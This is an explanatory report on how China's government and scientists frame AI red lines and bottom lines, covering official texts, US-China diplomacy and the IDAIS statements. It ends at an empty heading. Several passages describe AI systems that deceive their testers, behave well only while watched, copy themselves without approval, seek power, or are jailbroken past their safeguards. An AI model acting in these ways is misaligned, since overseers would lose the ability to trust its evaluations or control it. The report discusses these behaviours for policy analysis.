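# China's government and scholars on AI red lines and bottom lines

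## What red lines and bottom lines mean in Chinese AI policy

In Chinese politics a red line (红线) is a limit that nobody may cross, and a bottom line (底线) is a minimum condition that must always hold. Both terms are older than the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), and officials use them for everything from workplace accidents to Hong Kong. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for governing AI internationally. Since then Chinese leaders, regulators and scientists have said that AI must not cross certain lines.

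China's government and scholars draw red lines and bottom lines in different places, which is hard to see because they use the same terms. "AI must not help make biological weapons" could be a rule about what developers build, how a finished system responds, or what users do with it. Each reading applies to a different party and requires different evidence.

### Capability, behaviour and use

A capability line limits what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A behaviour line limits what the system itself does. A use line bans something that people or states do with AI.

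Under a capability line, a model that knows enough biology to help design a dangerous pathogen is in violation even if it refuses every request. To find out the most the model can do, an inspector would have to test it with its refusals switched off, because a model trained to decline can look just like one that doesn't know. The inspector would also have to ask specialists whether the model's answers would get an amateur past the hard steps. To comply, the developer has to remove the knowledge or never put it in, because a filter added later leaves it in the model. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a similar approach by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which recommended in 2025 that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training.

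If the model gives the help, it has crossed a behaviour line. To check for this, the inspector must test the system as released, including its safeguards, and see whether anyone can get the help from it. An average failure rate is not enough, because people deliberately search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and a system that refuses 999 times in 1,000 may still help the one person who would misuse it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the burden of proof on developers and concludes that they probably cannot meet it for many current language models.

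Red lines are also hard to define. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* points out that what counts as effective weapons advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. The same textbook paragraph can be useless to one reader but give another the information they were missing. The OECD post offers a workable approach, which is to mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case.

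Finally, a person who uses the model's answer to make a weapon crosses a red line on how AI is used. An inspector may not need to examine the model, because the evidence is in a laboratory, in purchase records and perhaps in chat logs. Governments usually enforce such lines by punishing people afterwards, which is too late to prevent an epidemic.

Both of these Western pieces sort red lines into uses and behaviours and have no separate category for capability. The omission matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can train such a model to stop refusing requests, and then only the limits of its capability and the law can prevent them from using it to make a weapon. Chinese companies release many of these models, and Sheehan and Singer report that the TC260 guidance already lists the danger that criminals will use them to train "malicious models".

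### A prohibition and a floor

"Red line" is the simpler of the two Chinese terms and means something that must not happen. A June article on workplace safety in Hunan Daily (2026), a provincial newspaper, quotes Xi's rule that development must never come at the cost of human life, which he calls an uncrossable red line.

A bottom line is a minimum, such as the lowest price a seller will take in everyday Chinese usage. As a policy term, it means something officials must preserve, with some freedom over how. But "bottom line" and "red line" overlap in meaning. In Hong Kong in 2017, Xi said that threats to national sovereignty touched the "bottom line", and the English version used "red line". The choice of term alone is therefore weak evidence of how strict a rule is.

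"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) is a more specific term that means working out the worst that could happen, preparing for it, and holding a minimum while trying for the best result. In *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*, a study of Mao Zedong's use of the idea, Kong (2022) traces it to Mao's insistence on basing policy on the worst possibility, and quotes Xi praising the habit as important political experience. Under Xi it became part of officials' training. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's study material *二级中心组理论学习专项辅导材料* (2019) covers a seminar on the subject that Xi opened for provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. The "major risks" on its agenda ranged across the economy and society, and Xi's opening speech already called for faster legislation on AI, gene editing and autonomous driving.

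In May 2023 the Party's National Security Commission held a meeting that discussed both the security governance of AI and preparation for extreme scenarios. The key sentence appeared in English in two versions. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* used the official news agency's translation, in which the country must prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'* used a literal translation, "bottom-line thinking and worst-case scenario thinking". The official practice extends beyond that meeting. Xi'an International Studies University's bilingual glossary entry *Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios* (2021) uses its title to translate 底线思维 (literally "bottom-line thinking"), which keeps the idea of a worst case but drops the idea of a minimum.

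Bottom-line thinking is therefore compatible with quite permissive rules. For example, an official can practise it by writing an emergency plan for a runaway AI system, without forbidding developers from building such a system.

### Safety, security and control

In AI policy, the bottom line is usually *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the term covers concerns ranging from catastrophic accidents to the cybersecurity of models and the censorship of political topics, and he writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear. TC260 itself translates the term inconsistently. The copy of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) circulated by SESEC, a European standards project, uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle.

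The political sense is still in use. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks from AI, including the threat to the security of the political regime. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that this sense comes first in practice, citing standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a case of "undermining national unity", so a chatbot could presumably fail a Chinese safety test by describing it neutrally.

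Sheehan found that the Party's main policy document of July 2024 uses the word differently. It lists AI *anquan* with food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and covers the control of AI-generated content separately. These findings don't really conflict, because they concern different documents. China's binding AI rules have mostly regulated content, while the leadership's broader plans have begun to treat AI as the same kind of hazard as industrial disasters and epidemics.

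"Controllable" (可控) also has several meanings. For AI, it can mean that humans can stop or correct a system, that the Party keeps control of the system's output, or that no foreign supplier can cut it off. The last meaning has a long history. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) recounts that when Beijing asked for "secure and controllable" technology in the 2010s, many foreign companies saw this as a way to shut them out. Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) reports that Xi argued China should adopt only foreign technology that is "controllable".

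A single official summary can use "controllable" in two senses. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. In it, Xi calls for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) base of AI hardware and software, which is about chips and self-reliance. A few paragraphs later he wants to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", which is about risk.

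The human sense has since become more prominent. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies a July 2026 speech as Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) specifically over AI, meaning that humans become unable to direct, correct or stop a system. She doubts that the leadership means quite the same thing by the term as foreign safety researchers do. Sheehan and Singer suggest one reason when they describe the fear as AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control, since a ruling party may not see the loss of human control and the loss of its own control as separate worries.

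### What the official English leaves out

Xi gave that speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, and the text is available in both languages as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). In Chinese he called on countries to 筑牢安全底线, literally "build a firm safety bottom line". The official English is "strengthen the line of security". The version on the website of China's legislature has the same phrase, so the wording was not one office's mistake.

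The Chinese describes a floor, or minimum, but a reader of the English translation will picture a defensive perimeter to reinforce against attackers. The translation also renders *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, as "security".

Elsewhere in the speech the same word becomes "secure", "safe" and "safety and security". Xi wanted AI to be 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), but the official English has "safe, secure and controllable", which omits reliability. The official version also renders a question about algorithms in decision-making as "How to ensure security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), an independent translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Much of this looks like translators varying their wording, and nothing here shows an intent to mislead.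 But anyone who searches official English texts for bottom lines on AI will undercount them.

### A scholar's bottom line

Bottom-line thinking is vague unless it specifies the worst case and what must hold. Weng (2025) tries to specify both in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the Party trains senior officials. His worst case is an AI "Chernobyl", in which AI escapes human control, and values, technology and social order collapse together. He argues that planners should treat this as certain rather than improbable. He also thinks ordinary risk management focuses too narrowly on how a danger unfolds and what damage it does, and neglects who or what caused the danger and what the damage leads to later.

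From this he derives three tests:

- **Transparency.** Small errors by data suppliers, engineers and users pile up until nobody can assign blame, and blame would not undo a catastrophe anyway. So independent auditors must be able to trace an algorithm's decisions, the system must show users what it is about to do and why, and data must carry a record from collection to deletion.
- **Prevention.** Each system has a safety threshold, the point in its development beyond which humans can no longer control the risk. Developers must build in defences before it gets there, including a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker.
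- **Blocking.** Today's AI must not pass its harms on to later generations. Weng counts energy use, misuse of stored biometric data and the erosion of human work among them.

Some of the proposals are concrete. A "capability–risk" list would put any model that can write code on its own into a high-risk class with monthly audits. Robots that can act physically would require a deposit proportional to the most damage they could do. Developers would carry lifetime responsibility for extreme failures. The list is close to a capability line because it sorts systems by what they can do, but models in the top class would be audited, not banned. The blocking test also covers matters far removed from Chernobyl, such as the share of human teachers in a kindergarten.

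The threshold is the weak point in Weng's proposal. He gives no measurement for it, and he wants developers to recalibrate it continuously to balance safety against efficiency, with compensation for users when a change lowers the safety level. Because developers could lower the threshold for the sake of efficiency, it is unclear whether it counts as a bottom line.

### Whose words count

Weng's article shows what someone at a Party institution can publish, but it doesn't show what the Party has decided. The best evidence for that is Xi's own speeches and the Party leadership's formal decisions. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, is almost as good a source but harder to interpret. In November 2026 it published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest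 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay's key term, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous, since it can mean an "intelligence explosion" or a looser "burst".

The foreign ministry presents the state's position to other countries, often in response to a particular event or statement. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) describes how the ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow AI development as "fearmongering" in September 2026, the same month that Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. The two positions are compatible, but the ministry's line is a poor guide to opinion in the country at large. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that Chinese technologists and policy specialists were sceptical about a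 slowdown, while officials pushed back.

The CAC is the regulator that matters most for companies. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance. Companies must file a public chatbot with the CAC before they can legally launch it in China. TC260, which works under the CAC, issues frameworks that are not binding but tend to turn into standards. A draft plan for such standards followed the first framework within four months.

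Senior academics have more influence than their titles suggest. Sheehan says they fill government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, while Chinese executives say less. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan, issued ethical norms stating that AI should always be under human control. Xi's initiative used nearly the same words two years later. But when such scholars sign statements with foreign colleagues, they commit only themselves. The same caution applies to the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the founders of this network present it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports on the field and helps write safety frameworks, has expertise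 and contacts but no power to make rules.

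## What the Chinese government says AI must not do or be used for

China's basic international position on AI is still the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, which Xi cited again in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text (2023) has eleven clauses. Five deal with aims and procedures, such as ethics reviews and a possible UN institution for AI, and the other six contain something like a limit.

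| Clause | What China opposes or asks for | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation or interfering in other countries | Use |
| AI for good | Joint action against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminals; a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI | Use, but nothing specific for the military |
| Equality of states | No exclusive groups, supply-chain disruption or other barriers that hold back a country's AI | Other states' technology policy |
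| Testing and control | Tests by risk level; AI that "always remains under human control" | Behaviour |
| Privacy | No theft, tampering, leaking or illegal collection of personal information | Use |
| Fairness | No bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Design and behaviour |

None of these is a capability line. Testing by risk level comes closest, because a government could ban building any system at the top level. But China did not define the levels or say what should happen to a system that does badly in testing.

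The misuse clause depends on who the user is. It covers terrorists and criminals but mentions no particular act, so a government that used AI to design a pathogen would fall outside it. (The same clause does ask for respect for international law, which already bans biological weapons.)

The demand for human control is the most ambitious item and the vaguest. It applies to "R&D entities", meaning whoever develops AI, and appears in a list with explainability and accurate data. A developer could claim to comply by adding an off switch, by having a person approve each important action, or just by monitoring the system. The Initiative doesn't specify which of these would be enough.

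China uses the word "oppose" four times in the Initiative. Two of these uses concern "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, not how AI behaves or what people do with it. The likely target is American export controls on chips.

China's submission to a UN science and technology commission (2025) includes the Chinese original, which uses neither 红线 (red line) nor 底线 (bottom line). The original differs from the English in a few places. In Chinese, China opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate opinion and interfere abroad. Only a country that is ahead has such an advantage, so this sounds like a complaint about the United States, while the English sounds like a rule for everyone. In the Chinese version, China also accuses those who obstruct other countries' AI of doing so "maliciously"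 (恶意), a word the translators left out.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The government's next big international text sets fewer limits. Most of the thirteen items in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at that year's WAIC, are about spreading AI, and cover infrastructure, data, energy, and training for developing countries. Item 10, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, management by category and tier, a testing and evaluation system, better data security, more research spending, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse.

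All of these are things to do rather than things to avoid. The plan has no "oppose" clause and nothing on military use, and it does not repeat the demand that AI always remain under human control. It includes "controllability" only as a general goal. The Chinese original also has 安全可控 (safe and controllable) as a general goal. Neither version contains a red line or bottom line, so the translation left nothing out on this point.

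Even the complaint about technology barriers is milder. Item 2 calls on countries to "reduce and remove" them without blaming anyone, and item 5 calls for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which implies that some technology is sensitive.

The Initiative and the Action Plan probably differ on human control because they are different types of document, not because Beijing changed its mind, since Xi repeated the demand a year later. China wrote the Initiative in its own name, whereas the Action Plan was a call for other governments and companies to join in. The Shanghai Declaration, which the same conference issued in 2024, falls between the two. Its signatories promise to combat disinformation, but mention human decision-making only as a basis for using AI to police AI.

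Item 10 also improves on the Initiative by calling for countries to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. This is bottom-line thinking, though the plan doesn't use the term.

### Stop buttons and autonomous killing

Some of China's most specific limits came before the Initiative. On 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told a Security Council meeting on AI that safety was "the bottom line that must be upheld", according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He wanted countries to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that humans could "press the pause button at critical moments". China's own English version, Zhang's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has "stop button" instead of "pause button".

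The ban on autonomous killing is a behaviour line, much firmer than anything in the Initiative. But Zhang did not define "autonomous", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a weapon that picks its own targets after a human switches it on.

Zhang also asked leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". This request covers development as well as use, so it would apply before a company had built anything. No other official statement discussed here comes as close to a capability line. But each company would have to judge for itself what counts as risky or serious.

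The Initiative, issued three months later, did not mention the button, prohibit autonomous killing or call on anyone to avoid developing risky technology. On military AI, it called only for a "prudent and responsible attitude".

The speech's grievance did carry over. Zhang attacked "exclusive small clubs" for obstructing other countries' technology. Zhang attributes these clubs to "certain developed countries" in the UN record, but to "a certain developed country" in China's own version.

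### Nuclear weapons

The clearest limit China has accepted jointly with the United States concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

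Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). It was also an easy statement to make because, in Sullivan's view, neither country was about to hand its weapons over to AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that view and quotes him calling the statement "a good place to start".

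This is a use line, since it limits what states do with AI. It covers only the decision to launch, so states could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real or recommend a response. A president who had ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's assessment to go on would still comply with it.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has proposed that China and the United States fill this gap by agreeing on "red lines" for AI within nuclear command and communications, with detailed procedures for assessing risk. He prefers this to a total ban on AI in those systems, which he considers unrealistic. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia. Concordia AI summarises his argument in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

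Dawn reports that Xi listed four red lines in Lima, including Taiwan. Separately from those red lines, he and Biden only "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Loss of control

Xi gave the subject more attention in his July 2026 WAIC speech, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then said that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In the original Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve. Xi called AI a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability", whereas Zhang had warned in 2023 that it might run away "like a wild horse".

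He did not name any capability or kind of system that developers must not build. In the paragraph that mentions human control, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which restates the old complaint about export controls.

In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Arcesati finds one hint that Xi is worried about flaws in the models themselves: his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. But she also points to an essay in *Qiushi*, published the day before the speech, that seems to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power, which could be a concern even with a perfectly obedient AI.

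The November 2026 *Qiushi* essay describes a danger closer to what foreign safety researchers fear. According to a summary by the blogger jacquesthibs, the danger to human survival would come from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and could develop goals that conflict with human expectations.

Sheehan considers the essay's language strong, but the essay doesn't draw a red line or call for slowing down. Still, a Party journal has now published a description of the worst case in terms that Xi has not used in public. If he or the Politburo adopted the same language, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy.

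### What Beijing and Washington agreed in 2026

Official US–China talks on AI had lapsed after a single round in May 2024. When Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Concordia AI reports that China's announcement gave no topics. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader aim when he talked about a "race to the top" on safety and checking the brakes before setting off.

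Chinese specialists, none of whom spoke for the government, suggested many ideas for the agenda. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as joint exercises and a channel for reporting incidents. She worried that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy institute, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead a response.

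Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, which Beijing did not confirm at the time. In DigiChina's forum in July, after the eight weeks had passed, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still described the dialogue as "taking shape".

On September 14, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected a slowdown. Ten days later, at the White House, Xi said that China and the United States both had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump, who had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" and argued for unfettered development. Xi was thus more open to limits than Trump, though his government had ruled out the most drastic one. The two leaders' remarks were the first in which they jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, but they only stated positions.

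Two days later, the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's switch to calling AI "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry was being polite about the term and did not commit China to anything.

The two men met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", reversing his tone from September. Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. That would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it may be weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without having the final say. China's own record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail.

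China and the United States have both confirmed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the decision to hold a dialogue. The claim of "joint guardrails" rests mainly on statements by American officials, and Trump did not name any. None of these announcements includes a limit on what AI systems may be able to do, a way to check compliance or a slowdown.

### Concern or diplomacy

Lu thinks Beijing's concern has grown as Chinese models have approached the frontier. She says in DigiChina's forum that while the models lagged, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general models behind many products) as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Leaders mentioned safety in passing or at the end of their speeches. Xi gave it a prominent place in July 2026, and he had already given it more attention at a national science conference a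 few days earlier.

This explains the change in emphasis better than it explains the red lines themselves. In 2023, when Chinese models were further behind, Zhang had already asked for a stop button and the Initiative had already demanded human control. Xi now says more about the subject and has begun to speak of losing control.

Other contributors to the forum see a bid for influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai that week, as a way to compete with Washington over global rules and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan writes that Beijing no longer tries to be subtle about recruiting friends outside the West. Xi's speech supports this view, since he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries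 and cooperation centres with six international groupings.

Lu suspects that the government is partly courting other countries and partly worried. She notes that a country seeking global leadership has to show that it shares other people's fears, and she leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Two details suggest that it isn't purely for show. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English summary of the speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the sentence on loss of control, which would be odd if Xi had included it mainly to impress foreigners. This is weak evidence, since summaries leave things out. The November essay is somewhat better evidence, because it appeared in a journal that the Party publishes for its own members.

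A more hostile suspicion is that Beijing wants talks to learn what American laboratories can do and how they test their models. The exchanges that some Chinese experts propose would certainly reveal some of this. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom Concordia AI quotes, wants the two countries to share methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). But she insists that the exchange be mutual, so the Americans would learn about Chinese models too. The charge is speculation for now, because neither government has published enough about the talks to show whether China has used them this way.

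A limit that put China at a disadvantage would be better evidence of its motives than any speech, and open-weight models are the obvious place to look for one. Schaefer calls their popularity a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and Xi endorsed open source again in July. Schaefer still expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some of these models, but she cannot tell whether it fears what the models might do or fears giving away know-how.

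## The red lines that Chinese scientists have signed

Chinese scientists have signed much more specific red lines than their government has. Most of these red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts agree on a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, founded the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

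### Three scientists and their signatures

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. In July 2025, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

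Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, has the closest ties to policymaking. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. In May 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted him welcoming an international summary of safety research as a sign of "shared commitment" at a time of "geopolitical fragmentation". He and Yao also warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in an article they co-wrote in *Science*.

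Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. His clearest route to officials on AI safety is IDAIS, whose participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings.

| Statement | Yao | Xue | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
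| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The first four IDAIS rows follow the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its Venice list omits Zhang, but another page about the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists him as a signatory, and his institute says he attended the meeting. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang but doesn't mention Xue, who may still have signed.

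### The five Beijing red lines

The most important of these texts is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting. Its signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese model developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The statement proposes five red lines, and the signatories planned to add more at later meetings.

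| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | "Be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability |
| Power seeking | "Take actions" to unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour |
| Weapons | "Substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Behaviour, judged by its effect |
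| Cyberattacks | "Be able to" carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | Capability |
| Deception | "Be able to" consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Capability |

The list therefore prohibits some capabilities and some actions. A system crosses the replication line if it could copy itself to another server without permission, even if it never does, while a system that could take over a company's accounts doesn't cross the power-seeking line until it tries. The signatories don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that any system able to negotiate, persuade people and manage money could use those skills to gain power, so a ban on the ability to gain power would rule out most useful AI agents.

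The replication line covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies, and it requires human assistance as well as approval for both. A system that could design its own successor after an engineer merely clicked "approve" would violate it. Whether a system can copy itself also depends on its permissions, because a model with no access to its own files cannot copy them. An inspector would therefore have to test the model together with its permissions.

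As worded, the red line on weapons allows a model to contain dangerous knowledge as long as it always refuses to share it. That rule offers little protection with open-weight models. The reference to the weapons conventions is odd, because those treaties bind states, not software.

The deception line protects the other four. If a system can reliably fool the people testing it, a good test result means little.

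Later summaries blur these distinctions. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, describes a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power, which turns a red line on behaviour into one on capability. The World Economic Forum did the reverse when it listed "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as a behavioural red line and cited the Beijing statement as a similar idea.

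To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they would know about the most advanced systems in their territory and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Oxford statement had already asked for something similar, both during training and before release, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Beijing signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

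The strongest sanction they proposed was to deny global market access to countries whose rules failed an international audit. This is awkward for Beijing because, unless China helped to run it, a system that shuts a country's AI out of foreign markets would resemble the "exclusive groups" and technology barriers that China opposes in its official texts.

The day after agreeing the statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The announcement does not name the officials or report any commitment from them.

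### From Venice to London

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) keeps the Beijing red lines and adds "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

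This is a more practical use of capability because reaching the threshold triggers scrutiny but is not itself forbidden, so regulators can act before a model crosses a red line. The signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, but only "in the longer term".

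The Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025 focused on deception and loss of control. The signatories stated that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for verifiable global red lines on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI, whose chief executive was a signatory, calls these "behavioral red lines" in its *Special Edition* (2025).

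Actions leave evidence, so it is easier to show that a system has crossed a red line on behaviour than to prove that it lacks an ability. But red lines on behaviour work poorly against deception, because a system that behaves well only while people are watching would appear to comply. The Shanghai signatories partly addressed this problem by asking for monitoring after release and for systems that are safe by design.

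The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in Chinese and English, and neither version contains the term "red line". The statement is about misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and mentions loss of control only as a risk further ahead. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely.

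They proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make this binding. They also proposed restricting the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, until society's defences improve.

The signatories singled out open-weight models because nobody can recall one after release. They wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which TC260 had already recommended in similar terms. The proposal to delay some open-weight releases goes further, and would hurt China, whose companies and diplomacy benefit from giving models away. Yao and Zhang both signed it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, had defended open models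 in an article in February 2025. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find.

By the signatories' own account, AI systems have come close to several of the Beijing lines and may have crossed some. In London they wrote that frontier systems can carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. They also reported that AI gives "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with using the internet alone. The Beijing line on weapons forbids AI that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories did not declare any line crossed, and the wording makes it hard to tell, since a laboratory protocol is not a weapon design and a human may still be directing the cyber operations. But if nobody is responsible for announcing a breach, developers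 can cross a red line without consequences.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

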